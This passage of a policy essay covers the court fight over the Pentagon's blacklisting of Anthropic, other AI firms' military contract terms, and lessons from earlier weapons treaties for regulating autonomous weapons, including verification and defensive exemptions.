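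The majority in Washington held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military can't use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could fail during an operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

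The two courts can both be right about the statutes, which define the risk differently, but they disagree about the government's motive. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

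Other developers accepted the Pentagon's wording. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement days after Anthropic's refusal. It allows all lawful purposes, but the military may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition may exclude very little, because no treaty bans such weapons and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgement, not a human decision on each attack. OpenAI also agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, which may be a stronger protection because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach them.

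By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The June memo also requires suppliers to get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. A contract can therefore keep one company's model out of a weapon, but the government can look for another supplier. Contracts can't replace a law, especially since a drone's targeting software doesn't need a frontier model.

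### Have early bans worked?

Supporters of early rules often cite three earlier treaties, but governments agreed to only one of them before armies had used the weapon widely.

| Treaty | Use before the treaty | United States, Russia and China | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Very little | All joined | No confirmed widespread use |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Decades of wide use | None joined | Recorded casualties fell by more than half from 1999 to 2013, then rose again |
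| Cluster-munition treaty, 2008 | Decades of wide use | None joined | Members destroyed their declared stocks by the end of 2023, but Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons since 2022 |

The laser protocol is the best precedent for banning a weapon before it does harm. It was adopted under the same convention that now handles autonomous weapons, and the major powers accepted it. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies keep the lasers they value for measuring distance and guiding bombs. That made it an easier case than autonomous drones, because few commanders wanted blinding lasers and many want the drones.

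An older agreement was less successful. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the agreement in 1907, when aeroplanes already existed, but Germany and France did not sign, and both bombed from the air in the First World War.

The landmine and cluster-munition treaties came only after these weapons had killed or maimed thousands of civilians, and the visible victims helped the campaigns succeed. Supporters of both treaties went outside the CCW, which requires consensus, because they could not get a ban there. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. Such a treaty would probably not include the United States or Russia at first, but it might still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but its forces have used hardly any antipersonnel mines since 1991. It did, however, supply them to Ukraine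 in 2024. Mine casualties fell after the treaty, but this was partly because some wars ended and clearance teams removed many mines.

In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, and they have since left. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they feared it would invade. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, just when the danger of war is highest.

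These precedents support early rules for weapons that armies can do without, but they give much less reason to expect a total ban on autonomy to hold. The ICRC's proposed limit on targeting people falls somewhere between the two. Armies want to hit enemy soldiers, but they could still let software steer a drone onto a soldier whom an operator had chosen. They would mainly lose the ability to have drones search for people after jamming had cut the link to the operator.

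### Verification, rivals and defence

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they can't tell whether a drone is legal just by looking at it, because that depends on its software. Suppose an inspector checked 300 randomly chosen drones from a fleet of 50,000 and found the banned mode on none. The inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the fleet, or 500 drones, had it, but the army could install it on every drone the next day.

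The cluster-munition treaty avoids this problem by using features that people can count and weigh. It permits some munitions that find their own targets, as long as each weapon releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms and able to destroy and deactivate itself. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise restrict small antipersonnel drones by size and warhead, though this would also restrict many remotely controlled drones. Secure logs of each launch would help investigators examine a suspicious attack, if the army agreed to hand them over.

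Some rules don't need perfect verification. The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and humanitarian law has always relied partly on reports made after violations occur. But secret violations matter more when they bring a large military advantage, so weak verification is a stronger argument against a broad ban than against a narrow one.

Governments worry about rivals mainly because autonomous weapons can attack through heavy jamming. If one side obeyed a ban on all autonomous weapons and the other didn't, only the side that broke it would have this ability, and the side that obeyed might lose battles. This problem is serious for a total ban but much less so for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Those may hit the user's own troops, so an army gains little by copying an enemy that uses them. Limits on time and area also hinder an army less in a front-line zone without civilians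 than in a city, so they would restrict armies most where a mistake would do the most harm.

Few of the main proposals would ban defences against drones and missiles, though the need for such defences is a strong objection to a total ban. The ICRC's limits would allow a gun that shoots down incoming drones. Directive 3000.09 also allows one, and exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review. An automatic gun that guards a border against infantry is a harder case. It is defensive, but it targets people, and it can't reliably distinguish attackers from people who are surrendering or lost. The ICRC would ban it. A government that thinks it needs such guns to hold a long border with few soldiers will object to that ban even if every other country obeys it.
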